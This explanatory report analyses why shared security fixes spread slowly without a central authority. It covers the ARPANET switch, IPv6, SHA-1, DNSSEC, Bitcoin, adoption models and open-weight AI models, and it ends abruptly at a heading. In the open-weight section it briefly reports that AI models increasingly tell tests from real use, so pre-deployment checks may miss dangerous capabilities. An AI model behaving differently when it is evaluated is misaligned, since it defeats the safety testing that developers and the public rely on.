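# Why coordinated security upgrades stall in systems without a central authority

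## What a mandatory fix is and who has to install it

A mandatory fix is a change to a shared technical system that gives its full benefit only if all or nearly all the parties in that system install it. Most software updates, such as a patch to a word processor, benefit whoever installs them even if nobody else does. But two computers can exchange data only if both follow the same protocol, the rules for formatting and passing on that data. If a weak old protocol stays in use beside a stronger one, people who have already upgraded are still at risk. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) warns that an attacker can pick the weaker protocol, or force its use by claiming not to understand the stronger one.

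"Mandatory" here describes what the fix needs in order to work, though often nobody has the power to impose it. The internet, the web and Bitcoin have all needed such changes, and no single organisation could order them. Developers of AI models that anyone can download now face a similar problem.

### The ARPANET switch of 1983

One early network, the ARPANET, did have somebody in charge. The US Department of Defense paid for this research network, which began regular operation in the early 1970s and was the ancestor of today's internet. Its computers, or hosts, communicated using a protocol called NCP, whose designers had assumed a single uniform network. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts that NCP could not handle the packet radio and satellite networks the department later built. NCP also allowed only 256 addresses, which were clearly going to be too few,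 according to the Internet Society (2016). Two protocols, TCP and IP, replaced it and still carry internet traffic.

*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) required each organisation with a host to start putting TCP/IP on its own machines no later than January 1982, and scheduled NCP to go out of service on 1 January 1983. Until then, a few hosts running both protocols would relay messages between machines that had only one. Postel roughly estimated the relaying load by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, so 200 hosts split evenly would give a load of 10,000. Because he expected most hosts to run both protocols for part of the year, his own forecast peaked at 3,825 (85 times 45) in September 1982. He called the exercise speculative, but the reasoning holds, because two hosts with no protocol in common need a third machine between them and somebody has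 to keep that machine running.

The managers then rehearsed the cutover. They controlled the switching computers, called Interface Message Processors (IMPs), that carried all ARPANET traffic. On 1 October 1982 the IMPs rejected all NCP traffic for four hours, according to BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority governance after TCP IP cutover*, and longer trials followed in November and December. Johnson and Muuss (1982) told a technical mailing list that the January date was "rock solid", but many sites were not ready. A Carnegie Mellon notice of 23 December, preserved in self-issued.info's *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, reported stable communication with only a handful of other sites and predicted months of poor service.

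Malis (2020), in *Question*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, describes New Year's Day 1983 in the operations centre. Malis, the engineer who had written the filter for the IMPs, turned off NCP host by host and took calls from unhappy site managers. The switch was less absolute than its reputation. Malis worked from an official list of hosts allowed to keep using NCP, and turned the filter off again for sites that won a reprieve. BTW Media counted 44 exempt address entries in mid-January, 25 of them due to convert on 1 February. When Smallberg (1983), in *Who talks TCP?*, tried every machine in the official host table on 11 and 12 January, 171 of 323 accepted a remote login over TCP. That figure somewhat understates the conversion, since 64 of the machines appeared to be dead and the table included hosts on other networks. McKenzie (2020), in *Question*, a reply in the same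 thread, put the end of the conversion at June 1983.

The switch from NCP took about six months beyond the deadline, even though the network had only a few hundred machines and the Defense Department gave the orders. The managers had a control point, meaning a party or piece of software that many others depend on and that can refuse whatever still runs the old version. A host's owner could keep NCP indefinitely, but without an exemption he would have no one to exchange messages with.

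When everyone switches to a new version on a single date, engineers call it a flag day. Thaler wrote that a flag day becomes "impractical or even impossible" with a large number of parties, and that the old and new versions then have to run side by side, perhaps for a very long time.

### Four systems that nobody runs

IPv6 is a new version of the IP half of TCP/IP. Every packet of data on the internet carries the numerical address of the device it is going to. In IPv4, the version in use since the ARPANET switch, addresses are 32 binary digits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. There are more people than that, and many own several devices. IPv6, a standard since 1998, has addresses of 128 digits, enough for roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸. But a device that supports only IPv4 cannot read an IPv6 packet. Internet providers have to carry the new packets, and websites have to answer at new addresses.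 A provider that has upgraded still has to connect its customers to every website that has not.

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a bank. Its ledger is a chain of blocks, each a batch of payments, and thousands of computers called nodes keep copies of it. A node checks every new block against Bitcoin's rules and rejects any that breaks them. The blocks are linked by a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, called its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Each block contains the hash of the block before it, so altering an old payment would break every later link. Miners add a new block about every ten minutes. They compete to do so by varying the block until its hash falls below a set threshold, and the winner collects new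 coins and fees.

The complaint about Bitcoin was that a rule capped each block at one megabyte. A simple payment takes 250 bytes, so the cap allowed 4,000 payments per block, or just under seven a second worldwide. Raising it would have required miners to build bigger blocks and node operators to install software that accepted them. It also involved the exchanges, where people trade bitcoin for ordinary money, because if miners and node operators disagreed and the chain split, each exchange had to decide which of the two chains to list as Bitcoin.

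SHA-1 is also a hash function, and it caused problems on the web. A browser that connects to a bank needs proof that the machine at the other end is the bank's. The website supplies a certificate, a small file that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. It carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation the browser's makers trust to verify that link. The authority signs a hash of the file rather than the whole file, and for years it usually computed that hash with SHA-1.

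Two files with the same hash can therefore share a signature. An attacker who constructs such a pair can ask an authority to sign the harmless file, then move the signature to the other, which might be a certificate for somebody else's website. SHA-1 hashes are 160 binary digits long, so finding a matching pair by brute force should take around 2⁸⁰ attempts, but cryptographers found shortcuts that needed far fewer. The remedy was to move to a stronger function, which required certificate authorities to stop signing SHA-1 hashes, websites to replace their certificates, and browsers to stop accepting the old ones. A website that replaced its certificate early was not much safer, because a forged certificate in its name would still fool its visitors as long as browsers accepted SHA-1.

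DNSSEC protects the step before a connection begins, when a computer looks up the address for a domain name. The computer sends the name to a server called a resolver. For a name ending in .org, the resolver queries one of the internet's root servers to find the .org directory, then queries that directory to find the domain's own server, which supplies the address. In the original design, none of these answers is signed, so someone who slips in a false answer can send the user to a machine of their choosing.

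With DNSSEC, the holder of a domain signs its records, the operator of the directory one level up vouches for the holder's key, and the operator of the root vouches for the directory's key. A validating resolver checks this chain, starting from a trust anchor, the root's public key, which it already has. For this to work, the domain holder has to sign the records, the registrar (the company that sold the name) has to pass the key's details up to the directory, and the resolver, usually run by the user's internet provider, has to check the signatures and reject records that fail. DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the name is signed and the resolver checks the signature, and many names are unsigned.

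Two of these four were not mainly security fixes. IPv6 answers a shortage of addresses, and the block size dispute was about capacity. Bucknall and colleagues list IPv6 among the secure protocols that spread slowly, but that is a loose use of "secure". The ARPANET switch was not about security either. These cases are still useful because getting thousands of separate owners to install something whose value depends on the other owners is hard in much the same way whatever the fix is for. They are a poorer guide to how urgent a security fix is. An operator who runs short of addresses notices the shortage and can often share the existing ones among more customers. A forged certificate may go unnoticed until after the theft, and attackers look for parties that have not upgraded.

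### Degrees of authority

In all four systems, some participants have more power than others. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, calls a function centralised when one entity, or a small group, has exclusive power to observe, capture, control or extract rent from it. He adds that "centralization is a continuum", and that engineers who decentralise one part of a system often move the concentration somewhere else. Servers all over the world look up domain names, but there is only one root, which a body called ICANN oversees. Browsers need certificate authorities. In many cryptocurrencies, according to Nottingham, mining power and coin ownership are considerably concentrated.

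The same goes for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most of the internet's standards. It has no members, and governments have no seats in it. David Clark, one of its leading figures, summed up its outlook at a 1992 meeting: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." Yet Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of its draft standards from 2010 to 2019.

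A mandatory fix depends less on that kind of general influence than on who can reject the old version and how many others would suffer if they did. The Task Force can publish IPv6, but it cannot stop a provider from carrying IPv4. The operators of the DNS root can sign it, but the owner of a domain further down may still leave their own records unsigned. A browser maker is in a stronger position because it can ship an update that rejects a whole class of certificates, which websites cannot ignore because their visitors use that browser. In Bitcoin, every node can refuse a block, but an ordinary node does so only for its own operator, and others may not notice. A refusal by a large exchange can affect many users.

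### Open-weight models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and a separate program loads the file and uses it to compute answers. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to it. If such a company finds a fault, it can replace the file, and every customer's next request will use the repaired model. The company's servers are therefore a control point at least as good as the ARPANET's switches.

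An open-weight model is one whose file the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. A downloaded copy runs without an internet connection, and nothing in the file makes it check for updates. The developer can publish a corrected version, remove the original from its own download page and ask users to switch, but it cannot change or delete copies on other people's disks and may not know they exist. People also make derivatives by training the model further on their own data (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, or compressing it to fit a smaller computer. Each derivative is a new file with different numbers in it, so a correction made for the original may not work on it.

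There is good reason to expect faults to surface after release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so pre-deployment checks could miss dangerous capabilities. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a developer learns of such a danger only after publishing the weights, its remaining option is a safety patch, a change to the released model, or to the software that loads and runs it, meant to remove the danger.

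Only some safety patches are mandatory fixes. If the software that loads a model has a flaw that lets an outsider take over the machine, each operator who patches it is protected immediately, as with the word processor. But if somebody could use the model to hurt other people, the danger comes from unpatched copies, and the people most likely to keep those are the ones the patch is meant to stop. An old copy of a model also works as well as it did when it was downloaded, whereas an ARPANET host that stayed on NCP was of little use to anyone beyond its own site. Many users do rely on other parties, such as a website that hosts the files or a cloud company that rents out computers, and any control points for open-weight models will have to be found there.

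## Checking whether anyone gains by upgrading first

Someone who wants to spread a mandatory fix should first work out whether it needs pushing. If the first party to install it gains more than the installation costs, the fix can spread with little more than publicity. Engineers call such a technology incrementally deployable. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) explains the term as "early adopters benefit".

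Many mandatory fixes fail that test. The networks that make up the internet use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and a mistaken or dishonest announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. Engineers have designed secure versions of BGP. But Avramopoulos (2016) points out in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* that a network that installs one alone pays for it and gets no security in return, although the benefits grow quickly once others join.

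### A model of adoption

Ozment and Schechter (2006) model this problem mathematically in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. Each user pays a fixed cost, c, to adopt the fix and gets a benefit, B(x), where x is the share of all users who have adopted. B(x) never falls as x rises. Users can see how many others have adopted, can switch the fix on at once, and lose nothing by waiting, so they wait until B(x) exceeds c. If B(x) is below c when x is close to zero, nobody starts, even when everybody would be better off if they all adopted. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

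The result depends on the shape of B. Under Metcalfe's law, an old rule of thumb, the value of a network to each user grows in proportion to the number of other users, so B is a straight line. Ozment and Schechter prefer a rule by Odlyzko and Tilly in which each new member adds less than the one before:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), with Q = e^M − 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and M is the benefit to each user when everyone has adopted. This choice of Q makes the curve start at zero and end at M. The tipping point is the share of adopters above which the next party gains by adopting without outside pressure, so it lies where B(x) equals c. Solving ln(1 + Qx) = c for x gives:

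x = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1)

Ozment and Schechter draw their curves without numbers, so the values here are only illustrative. If M is 3, in whatever unit measures both costs and benefits, Q is about 19.1. If adopting costs 2, universal adoption would leave every user better off by 1. But when only 10% have adopted, the benefit is 1.07, and the next adopter loses 0.93. The benefit reaches 2 when x is 6.39/19.09, or about 33%. Somebody has to get about a third of users to adopt at a loss before the rest will adopt voluntarily. A subsidy that halves the cost to 1 lowers the tipping point to 1.72/19.09, or about 9%.

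| Cost of adopting (M = 3) | Tipping point with the logarithmic benefit | Tipping point with a straight-line benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 17% |
| 1 | 9% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 59% | 83% |

Halving the cost from 2 to 1 cuts the tipping point by almost three quarters on the logarithmic curve but only by half on the straight line, because the logarithmic curve climbs steeply at the start. Nobody knows the shape of the curve for any real protocol, so these percentages are not forecasts. They suggest that a modest subsidy can lower the tipping point a great deal when a few early partners bring most of the benefit, and by less when each partner adds the same benefit.

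### Why authentication is harder

Authentication lets the receiver of a message check who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. Ozment and Schechter use email to explain the difficulty. Bob has installed software that checks signatures, and he receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery. If she has not adopted signing, it may be genuine or forged, and Bob cannot tell which.

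Someone who adopts the software can still accept unsigned mail, but then a forger only has to leave off the signature, and the software gains him almost nothing. If he refuses unsigned mail, he loses touch with everyone who has not upgraded. The full burden of adopting is therefore c plus the loss of that contact, which is greatest for the first adopter and shrinks as others join.

Suppose the software costs 1 and the lost contact costs 2(1 − x), which falls from 2 when nobody has adopted to 0 when everybody has. With M still at 3 and 20% of users having adopted, the benefit is 1.57, so an ordinary fix costing 1 would already be spreading unaided. But Bob's total cost is 2.6, so he loses 1.03 by checking signatures and refusing what fails. The benefit matches the total cost only at about 41% adoption, compared with 9% when nobody has to give up contact. The straight-line decline is arbitrary,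 but any sizeable cost of this kind raises the tipping point.

The extra cost disappears if Bob can reliably learn who signs, since he can then refuse unsigned messages from those senders only. SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer, partly solves this problem. The user's program records which servers have authenticated themselves and checks that they do so again, which leaves only the first connection exposed. This suits SSH because people mostly return to the same few servers, but web users constantly visit new sites. Ozment and Schechter hoped that domain owners would one day announce in DNSSEC-signed records which protections they had adopted.

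### Ways to reach the tipping point

Ozment and Schechter list six remedies. A government can impose a global mandate and fine everyone who does not adopt. The fine has to exceed c, because avoiding it is the first adopter's only benefit. A partial mandate obliges only enough users to reach the tipping point, perhaps the government's own agencies and suppliers, and leaves the rest to follow by choice. A promoter can bundle the fix with something useful from the first day. In the model, an extra benefit of 1 that does not depend on other users has the same effect as a subsidy of 1.

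A large organisation may also adopt for its own internal traffic and push x past the tipping point. Fax machines spread this way, after companies bought them to connect their own offices. Where no single organisation is big enough, several can adopt together, although somebody has to recruit them, draft the agreement and enforce it. The last remedy is a subsidy, which can go directly to adopters or pay for software that makes adoption cheaper for everyone. The US government funded software of this kind for DNSSEC.

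SSH is the clearest success among the paper's cases. It replaced older login commands with one that worked much the same way, and administrators who feared password theft could require it throughout their own organisation. The organisation then got nearly the full benefit at once, whatever outsiders did. Organisations also used IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic in general, for the private networks that connect staff to their employer. But this gave outsiders no reason to install it, so it did not spread further.

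A partial mandate also failed to spread HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, to most sites. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, and merchants and banks did. But in 2006 the web still had fewer than 300,000 of the necessary certificates, while .com alone had 40 million registered names. A mandate that covers the most obvious users may not lead anyone else to upgrade.

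Avramopoulos adds two remedies. In one, an insurer covers the investment of early adopters. If the cover convinces everyone to adopt, the insurer should have little to pay, whereas a subsidy costs money even when it works. The other is an election backed by enforceable promises to adopt. Both need an institution that the parties trust and that can enforce their commitments, and the internet has few such institutions.

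### What the model leaves out

In the worked figures every user has the same cost and the same benefit, but real users differ, and their differences can decide whether the upgrade spreads. Suppose that adopting costs nothing for 10% of users, 1 for 30% and 2 for the remaining 60%, so the average is 1.5. The first 10% adopt straight away, which raises the benefit to 1.07. Those whose cost is 1 then adopt, bringing the total to 40% and the benefit to 2.16, so the rest adopt too. If every user faced the average cost of 1.5, nobody would adopt until somebody had brought in 18% of them. A promoter therefore needs to know who has the lowest costs, and can learn little about that from the average.

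It also matters where the early adopters are in the network. Goldberg and Liu (2018), in *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, study upgrades that work only if every network on the path between two parties has installed them. In their model, a network upgrades once the connected group of upgraded networks it would join reaches a threshold size, which differs from one network to the next. Ten early adopters scattered around the world may therefore achieve less than five that are directly connected to each other. Goldberg and Liu look for the smallest set of early adopters that would lead every other network to upgrade. They prove that even a close approximation is hard to compute in general, and offer a method that finds a set no larger than a known multiple of the smallest one. A government using this method would still have to guess each network's threshold, because companies keep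 that kind of information private.

Costs are not necessarily fixed either, and Ozment and Schechter concede that they may fall as more users deploy. If the cost in the first example fell steadily from 2 to 1 as adoption rose from zero to 100%, the tipping point would drop from 33% to about 25%.

More seriously, Ozment and Schechter leave out disagreement by assuming that everyone would want the fix if enough others had it. Some parties may think the change would damage the system, as some did in Bitcoin's block size dispute, and for them the benefit is negative at any level of adoption. A subsidy might get them to comply, but showing them that others have adopted the change will not persuade them.

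The users in the model also don't look ahead. They respond to how many others have adopted so far, whereas a real company might adopt at a temporary loss because it expects others to follow. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that an industry of such companies won't get stuck with an inferior standard if all the firms have identical preferences and know it. The last firm to choose would switch if all the others had. Knowing this, the firm before it would switch too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm. But if firms are unsure what the others want, each may hold back from a change that all of them would have welcomed, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

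A large number of existing users makes upgrading first less attractive. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that when the move to a new standard has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary losses from incompatibility. The paper also identifies the opposite danger, excess momentum. A switch can strand the people who still depend on the old standard, so rapid adoption doesn't prove that the change was worth making.

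The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whom Ozment and Schechter cite, think network effects are common but see little evidence that they cause markets to fail, since the parties can bargain or governments can step in. Bargaining is more plausible among a dozen manufacturers than among millions of users who would each gain a little from a security fix. The model also has a mixed record. Ozment and Schechter expected a combination of remedies to get DNSSEC widely adopted by those who would benefit, but Bucknall and colleagues put its adoption in single digits twenty years later.

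### When security depends on the weakest member

In the adoption model every extra adopter helps a little, but in some systems an extra adopter may not help at all. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with a city wall. The wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort or, if attackers can climb over at the lowest point, on whoever built least. Varian also describes a "best shot" case, in which there are several walls and only the highest matters.

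In Varian's model, when security depends on total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride on it. When security depends on the weakest link, no party gains by doing more than the least motivated one, so that party sets the level for everyone. If costs vary between parties, a total-effort system becomes more reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can provide security cheaply. A weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because the group is also more likely to include somebody who finds security very expensive.

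SHA-1 certificates had a weakest-link element, because an attacker needed only one certificate authority that still used the old function.

Varian's legal remedies also differ. For total effort, he would fine the party that can prevent failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. For the weakest link, he recommends a standard of due care, with liability only for parties that fall below it. The standard also gives everyone a level of effort to aim for, which matters because a weakest-link game has many stable outcomes. If all the other parties make the same effort, whether low or high, matching it is the sensible choice. Varian treats the best of these outcomes as the likely one because all the parties prefer it.

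Laboratory evidence suggests otherwise for large groups. The best-known experiments are reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes them in detail. Texas A&M undergraduates played in groups of 14 to 16 and could not communicate. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7. The pay was 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest choice.

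The students' choices varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% had dropped to the lowest effort. The experimenters next made effort free, so that choosing the highest effort, 7, carried no risk, and 84% of the students chose it at once. When the original cost came back, 84% were down to the lowest effort within five rounds. They plainly understood the game, but near-perfect cooperation had not taught them to trust each other. When students played for the same payoffs in fixed pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, no clear trend appeared.

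The larger the group, the more confident each member has to be in every other member for cooperation to be worth the risk. Suppose that everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents, while choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others do the same and 10 cents if anyone does not. Choosing 7 therefore pays more on average if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. With one partner, that partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 has to be more than 95% likely to choose 7.

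Crawford also covers related experiments in which pay depended on the group's median effort, so that one straggler could not spoil the result. With minor exceptions, these groups of nine settled within ten rounds at the median they had started from, whether high or low. That looks more like an installed base, where people keep a mediocre standard because everybody already uses it.

The experiments, in which students played for between $5.74 and $35.30, show that large groups can fail to coordinate even when everyone understands their shared interest, if members can neither talk nor commit themselves. They do not show how often real upgrades fail among companies such as internet providers, which can negotiate, sign contracts and watch each other's progress. An operator who has paid for an upgrade also does not face the same cost again every round. Varian found that when parties in a weakest-link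 system move in turn, and each can see the previous party's move, they reach the best of the stable outcomes. Visible commitments by early adopters may therefore do more good than private encouragement. Most of the fixes in this report also give some benefit when one party refuses, so they usually face easier conditions than those in the game with the minimum.

### Adding security late

Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to retrofitting security into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles are material constraints on installing a protocol that already exists. Cryptographic checks use computing time, operators have to avoid interrupting service, and the new version has to work with the old one. That compatibility can create new routes for attack. Economic obstacles arise when installation is feasible but the incentives are wrong, typically because one party gains almost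 nothing until the others act. People used to an insecure service may also refuse to pay extra for security that they would have paid for had they never known a cheaper alternative.

In the adoption model, a practical obstacle mostly raises c, while an economic one mostly keeps B(x) low for early adopters. The two need different remedies, although in practice they mix. All the technical parts of HTTPS existed by the late 1990s, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. Certificates were expensive and difficult to install, and sites without HTTPS faced little direct penalty. Bucknall and colleagues credit the eventual change to Let's Encrypt, a service that made certificates cheaper and simpler to obtain, along with browser warnings about insecure sites and a US government requirement that federal websites support HTTPS by the end of 2016.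 Let's Encrypt lowered c, while the warnings and the federal rule made it worse to go without HTTPS.

Delay makes both kinds of obstacle larger. When a network has fifty users, its designers can persuade most of them to install a secure version, and anyone who refuses to deal with the rest loses few contacts. With fifty million users, the same 33% tipping point requires more than sixteen million early adopters. But waiting can also help, because designers cannot foresee every threat and a heavy specification can put users off. Bucknall and colleagues recall that OSI, an official rival to TCP/IP in the 1980s, became so complex in committee that working implementations were difficult to build, and it almost disappeared.

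Their main concern is a protocol new enough that the choice is still open. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, gives AI agents a standard way to use outside tools and data. By February 2026 it had more than 70,000 potential servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. An early method for registering with restricted servers was too demanding for many developers, and a study found flaws in 96.6% of the real servers it tested. The November 2025 specification introduced a replacement but kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

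Bucknall and colleagues claim to have found the conditions in which a security deficit could build up in MCP, but not to have measured one. A case from April 2026 shows how upgrades get harder as more servers are added. The firm OX Security reported that MCP's standard development kits passed commands from a configuration file to the operating system without checking them. Anthropic replied that the protocol treats those files as trusted and that developers of the host applications should add the safeguards. One proposed remedy would have let agents launch only verified servers. Every existing server of that type would have stopped starting until its author published a description in the new format, so each new server adds another author to persuade.

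## Making the new version work with the old: IPv6

Somebody has to make sure the parties that have upgraded can still communicate with those that have not, as on the ARPANET before its cutover. With IPv6, the networks that upgraded bore most of the cost.

The address fields of an IPv4 packet are too short for an IPv6 address, so a device that has only IPv4 cannot send packets to an IPv6-only device or answer one. *The Hidden Standards War* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2019), a study partly funded by ICANN, recounts that the leading proposal of January 1995 was still meant to work with IPv4. The engineers then found no way to reconcile address fields of different sizes and gave up on compatibility.

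They settled for dual stack, which means running IPv4 and IPv6 side by side on the same network or device. A dual-stack laptop uses IPv6 with websites that support it and IPv4 with the rest. According to Thaler, the first transition plan appeared less than a year after the IPv6 specification. The plan relied on every host eventually having IPv6, after which operators could quietly retire IPv4.

Dual stack is expensive for the operator that adopts it, which has to write its firewall rules twice, train staff in both protocols and track down programs that fail over one of them. Its machines still need IPv4 addresses, so the upgrade doesn't at first relieve the shortage that prompted it. A network that stays on IPv4 avoids these expenses and can still reach everyone, because the dual-stack networks still run IPv4. Kuerbis and Mueller point out that the holdouts will suffer only when large operators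 can credibly threaten to switch IPv4 off.

IPv6 therefore fits the tipping-point model badly, because a newcomer reaches the same internet over either protocol and gains little from other people's upgrades. Kuerbis and Mueller think dual stack might have worked if networks had adopted it quickly between 1994 and 1996, when the internet was small. But businesses had no reason to hurry. An engineer at the research firm BBN warned in 1994 that the new protocol might offer too little to compete with IPv4 and address sharing.

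### Ways to stretch IPv4

Network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one public IPv4 address. Each device in a home has a private address that works only within the home network. When a laptop opens a web page, the router replaces the private address with its own public one, attaches a port number (a 16-bit number that identifies the connection) and records which device is using that port. When the reply arrives at that port, the router uses the record to forward it to the laptop. Outsiders cannot normally start a connection, because the router has no record of where to send their packets. This matters little to people who only contact servers. *IP Addresses Through 2025* (Huston, 2026) estimates that more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion IPv4 addresses.

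NAT spread easily because a household or company could install it without asking anyone, even its internet provider, and benefited at once. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) uses it as the model of a change one party can make alone. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the direction of internet standards, wanted such workarounds to be temporary and have an exit plan, but they worked well enough to weaken the case for IPv6. Large providers now also run NAT inside their own networks so that many customers can share an address, although the equipment has to track every open connection.

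A company with more IPv4 addresses than it needs can also sell them. In Huston's price series, the price per address rose from just under $10 before 2016 to $45–60 at the end of 2021. Amazon was the largest buyer, apparently because business customers of its cloud service were slow to adopt IPv6. Prices fell once the big data centre companies had stocked up. The average was $22 in the forty days to 10 January 2026, when one large block sold for $9 per address. IPv4Center's *IPv4 Market Report August 2026* (2026) gives averages of about $19 for addresses from the North American registry and $21 for those from the European one. In CircleID's *IPv4 Pricing Through 2026*, the broker IPv4.Global forecasts a partial recovery for large blocks, but its income comes from sellers.

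Renting an IPv4 address can cost more than buying one. Amazon has charged half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50% across Google services, matching IPv4*. That is about $44 a year, or twice the January purchase price. The charge gives Amazon's customers a reason to adopt IPv6, but also a reason to buy IPv4 addresses and bring them to Amazon.

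Kuerbis and Mueller noted in 2019 that IPv6 could prolong the life of IPv4. Networks that move their traffic to IPv6 eventually need fewer IPv4 addresses, and if they sell the surplus, everyone else can stay on IPv4 more cheaply. Huston likewise thinks that IPv6 adoption has reduced demand for IPv4 addresses. The Dutch domain registry SIDN accepts in *Are we past peak IPv4?* that lower prices ease the pressure to switch, but welcomes them as a sign that IPv4 has entered its final phase.

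Translation between the two protocols, unlike NAT within IPv4, helps a network stop using IPv4. T-Mobile USA uses a method called 464XLAT and runs only IPv6 between its customers' phones and the edge of its network. Phones contact websites that have IPv6 directly. When a website has only IPv4, a translator at the edge swaps the phone's IPv6 address for a shared IPv4 one and reverses the swap for the reply. An old app that supports only IPv4 needs a second translator, inside the phone, which turns its packets into IPv6 to cross T-Mobile's network. The company could reuse its NAT equipment for this and had to maintain only one internal network instead of the two that dual stack would have required.

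### What the 50% figure counts

On 28 March 2026, the share of Google's users reaching its services over IPv6 passed one half for the first time, at 50.10% (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). Growth had been slow and uneven. Adoption across the internet passed 1% only in mid-2013, then rose from 3% to 15% between the start of 2015 and mid-2017 (CircleID, 2018). Google's figure had already reached 49.56% in June 2025 and barely changed over the next nine months.

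Other measurements are lower. APNIC, the registry that distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, uses small tests in online advertisements to record whether each user's device can fetch something over IPv6. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the result at 42% on 23 April, while Tom's Hardware quotes 43%. APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of internet users, because Google's advertising system may show more advertisements in one country than another on a given day. If 60% of users live in a country with 30% IPv6 and 40% in one with 70%, the correct average is 46%. An unweighted average would be 54% if the second country supplied 60% of the test results.

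Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other companies, reported 40%. This is a share of requests (Tom's Hardware describes it as packets), so heavy users count for more than light ones. None of these measurements covers China well. Jordi Palet, commenting under APNIC's article, noted that Google's statistics exclude the country and guessed that including it would raise the total above 65%. APNIC also distributes its advertisements through Google, which China blocks.

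Randy Bush, a veteran network engineer, objected that Google's number reflects only "us humans looking at youtube". His message to African network operators, *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026), put the IPv6 share at about 10% at the Seattle internet exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another. He said he had not looked at other exchanges. Palet's comment offers a partial explanation for the low share. Google, Meta and other large companies, which all use IPv6, keep copies of popular files inside internet providers' networks. A video may cross an exchange once and then go out to thousands of viewers from the local copy without crossing the exchange again.

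Both figures can be right, since a person who can use IPv6 does not use it for everything. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) reports that people generate most IPv6 traffic, and that a user's IPv6 share varies widely from day to day, depending on the services they visit. Only 12.5% of the 100,000 most popular websites were fully ready for IPv6. Many others supported IPv6 on their main page but loaded some of the page's contents from IPv4-only servers.

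### Differences between countries and networks

A shortage of addresses alone does not explain where IPv6 has spread. The table compares Ford's adoption figures with Huston's count of IPv4 addresses per person.

| Country | IPv6 adoption | IPv4 addresses per head |
|---|---|---|
| France | 73% | 1.26 |
| India | 72% | 0.03 |
| Italy | 17% | 0.93 |
| Spain | 10% | 0.68 |

India had a strong reason to adopt IPv6, with only about one IPv4 address for every 33 people. But a shortage of addresses doesn't fully explain which countries adopt it. France has almost twice as many IPv4 addresses per person as Spain, yet it is far ahead of Spain in adopting IPv6.

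IPv6 adoption is uneven partly because a handful of companies make the decision for a whole country. Kuerbis and Mueller compared the four largest networks in several national markets and found some with 80% of users on IPv6 competing against others with none. National figures therefore tend to jump when one big provider converts part of its network, then level off until someone invests again.

The study also compared countries statistically, using data for 2015 to 2017. In 169 of 215 countries, IPv6 capability never rose above 5%. Capability was higher in richer countries, and its correlation with GDP per head was 0.499. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that income explains, which is about a quarter. The study's conclusion mistakenly gives this share as nearly half. Capability was also somewhat higher where more companies competed, perhaps because new entrants had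 no old equipment to replace. These figures predate most of the rise in India's IPv6 capability, so income may matter less today.

Mobile networks have some practical advantages over fixed ones in moving to IPv6. Phone software was ready for IPv6 early, the translator can sit inside the phone, customers replace their phones every few years, and many mobile networks were growing fast. The country data supports this only weakly, since the correlation between mobile subscriptions and growth in IPv6 capability was just 0.192. Countries with more fixed broadband lines had more IPv6, mainly because those countries are rich. IPv6 lagged most clearly on companies' internal networks, where one of Kuerbis and Mueller's interviewees put it at 5 to 7% of traffic.

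### What moved the early adopters

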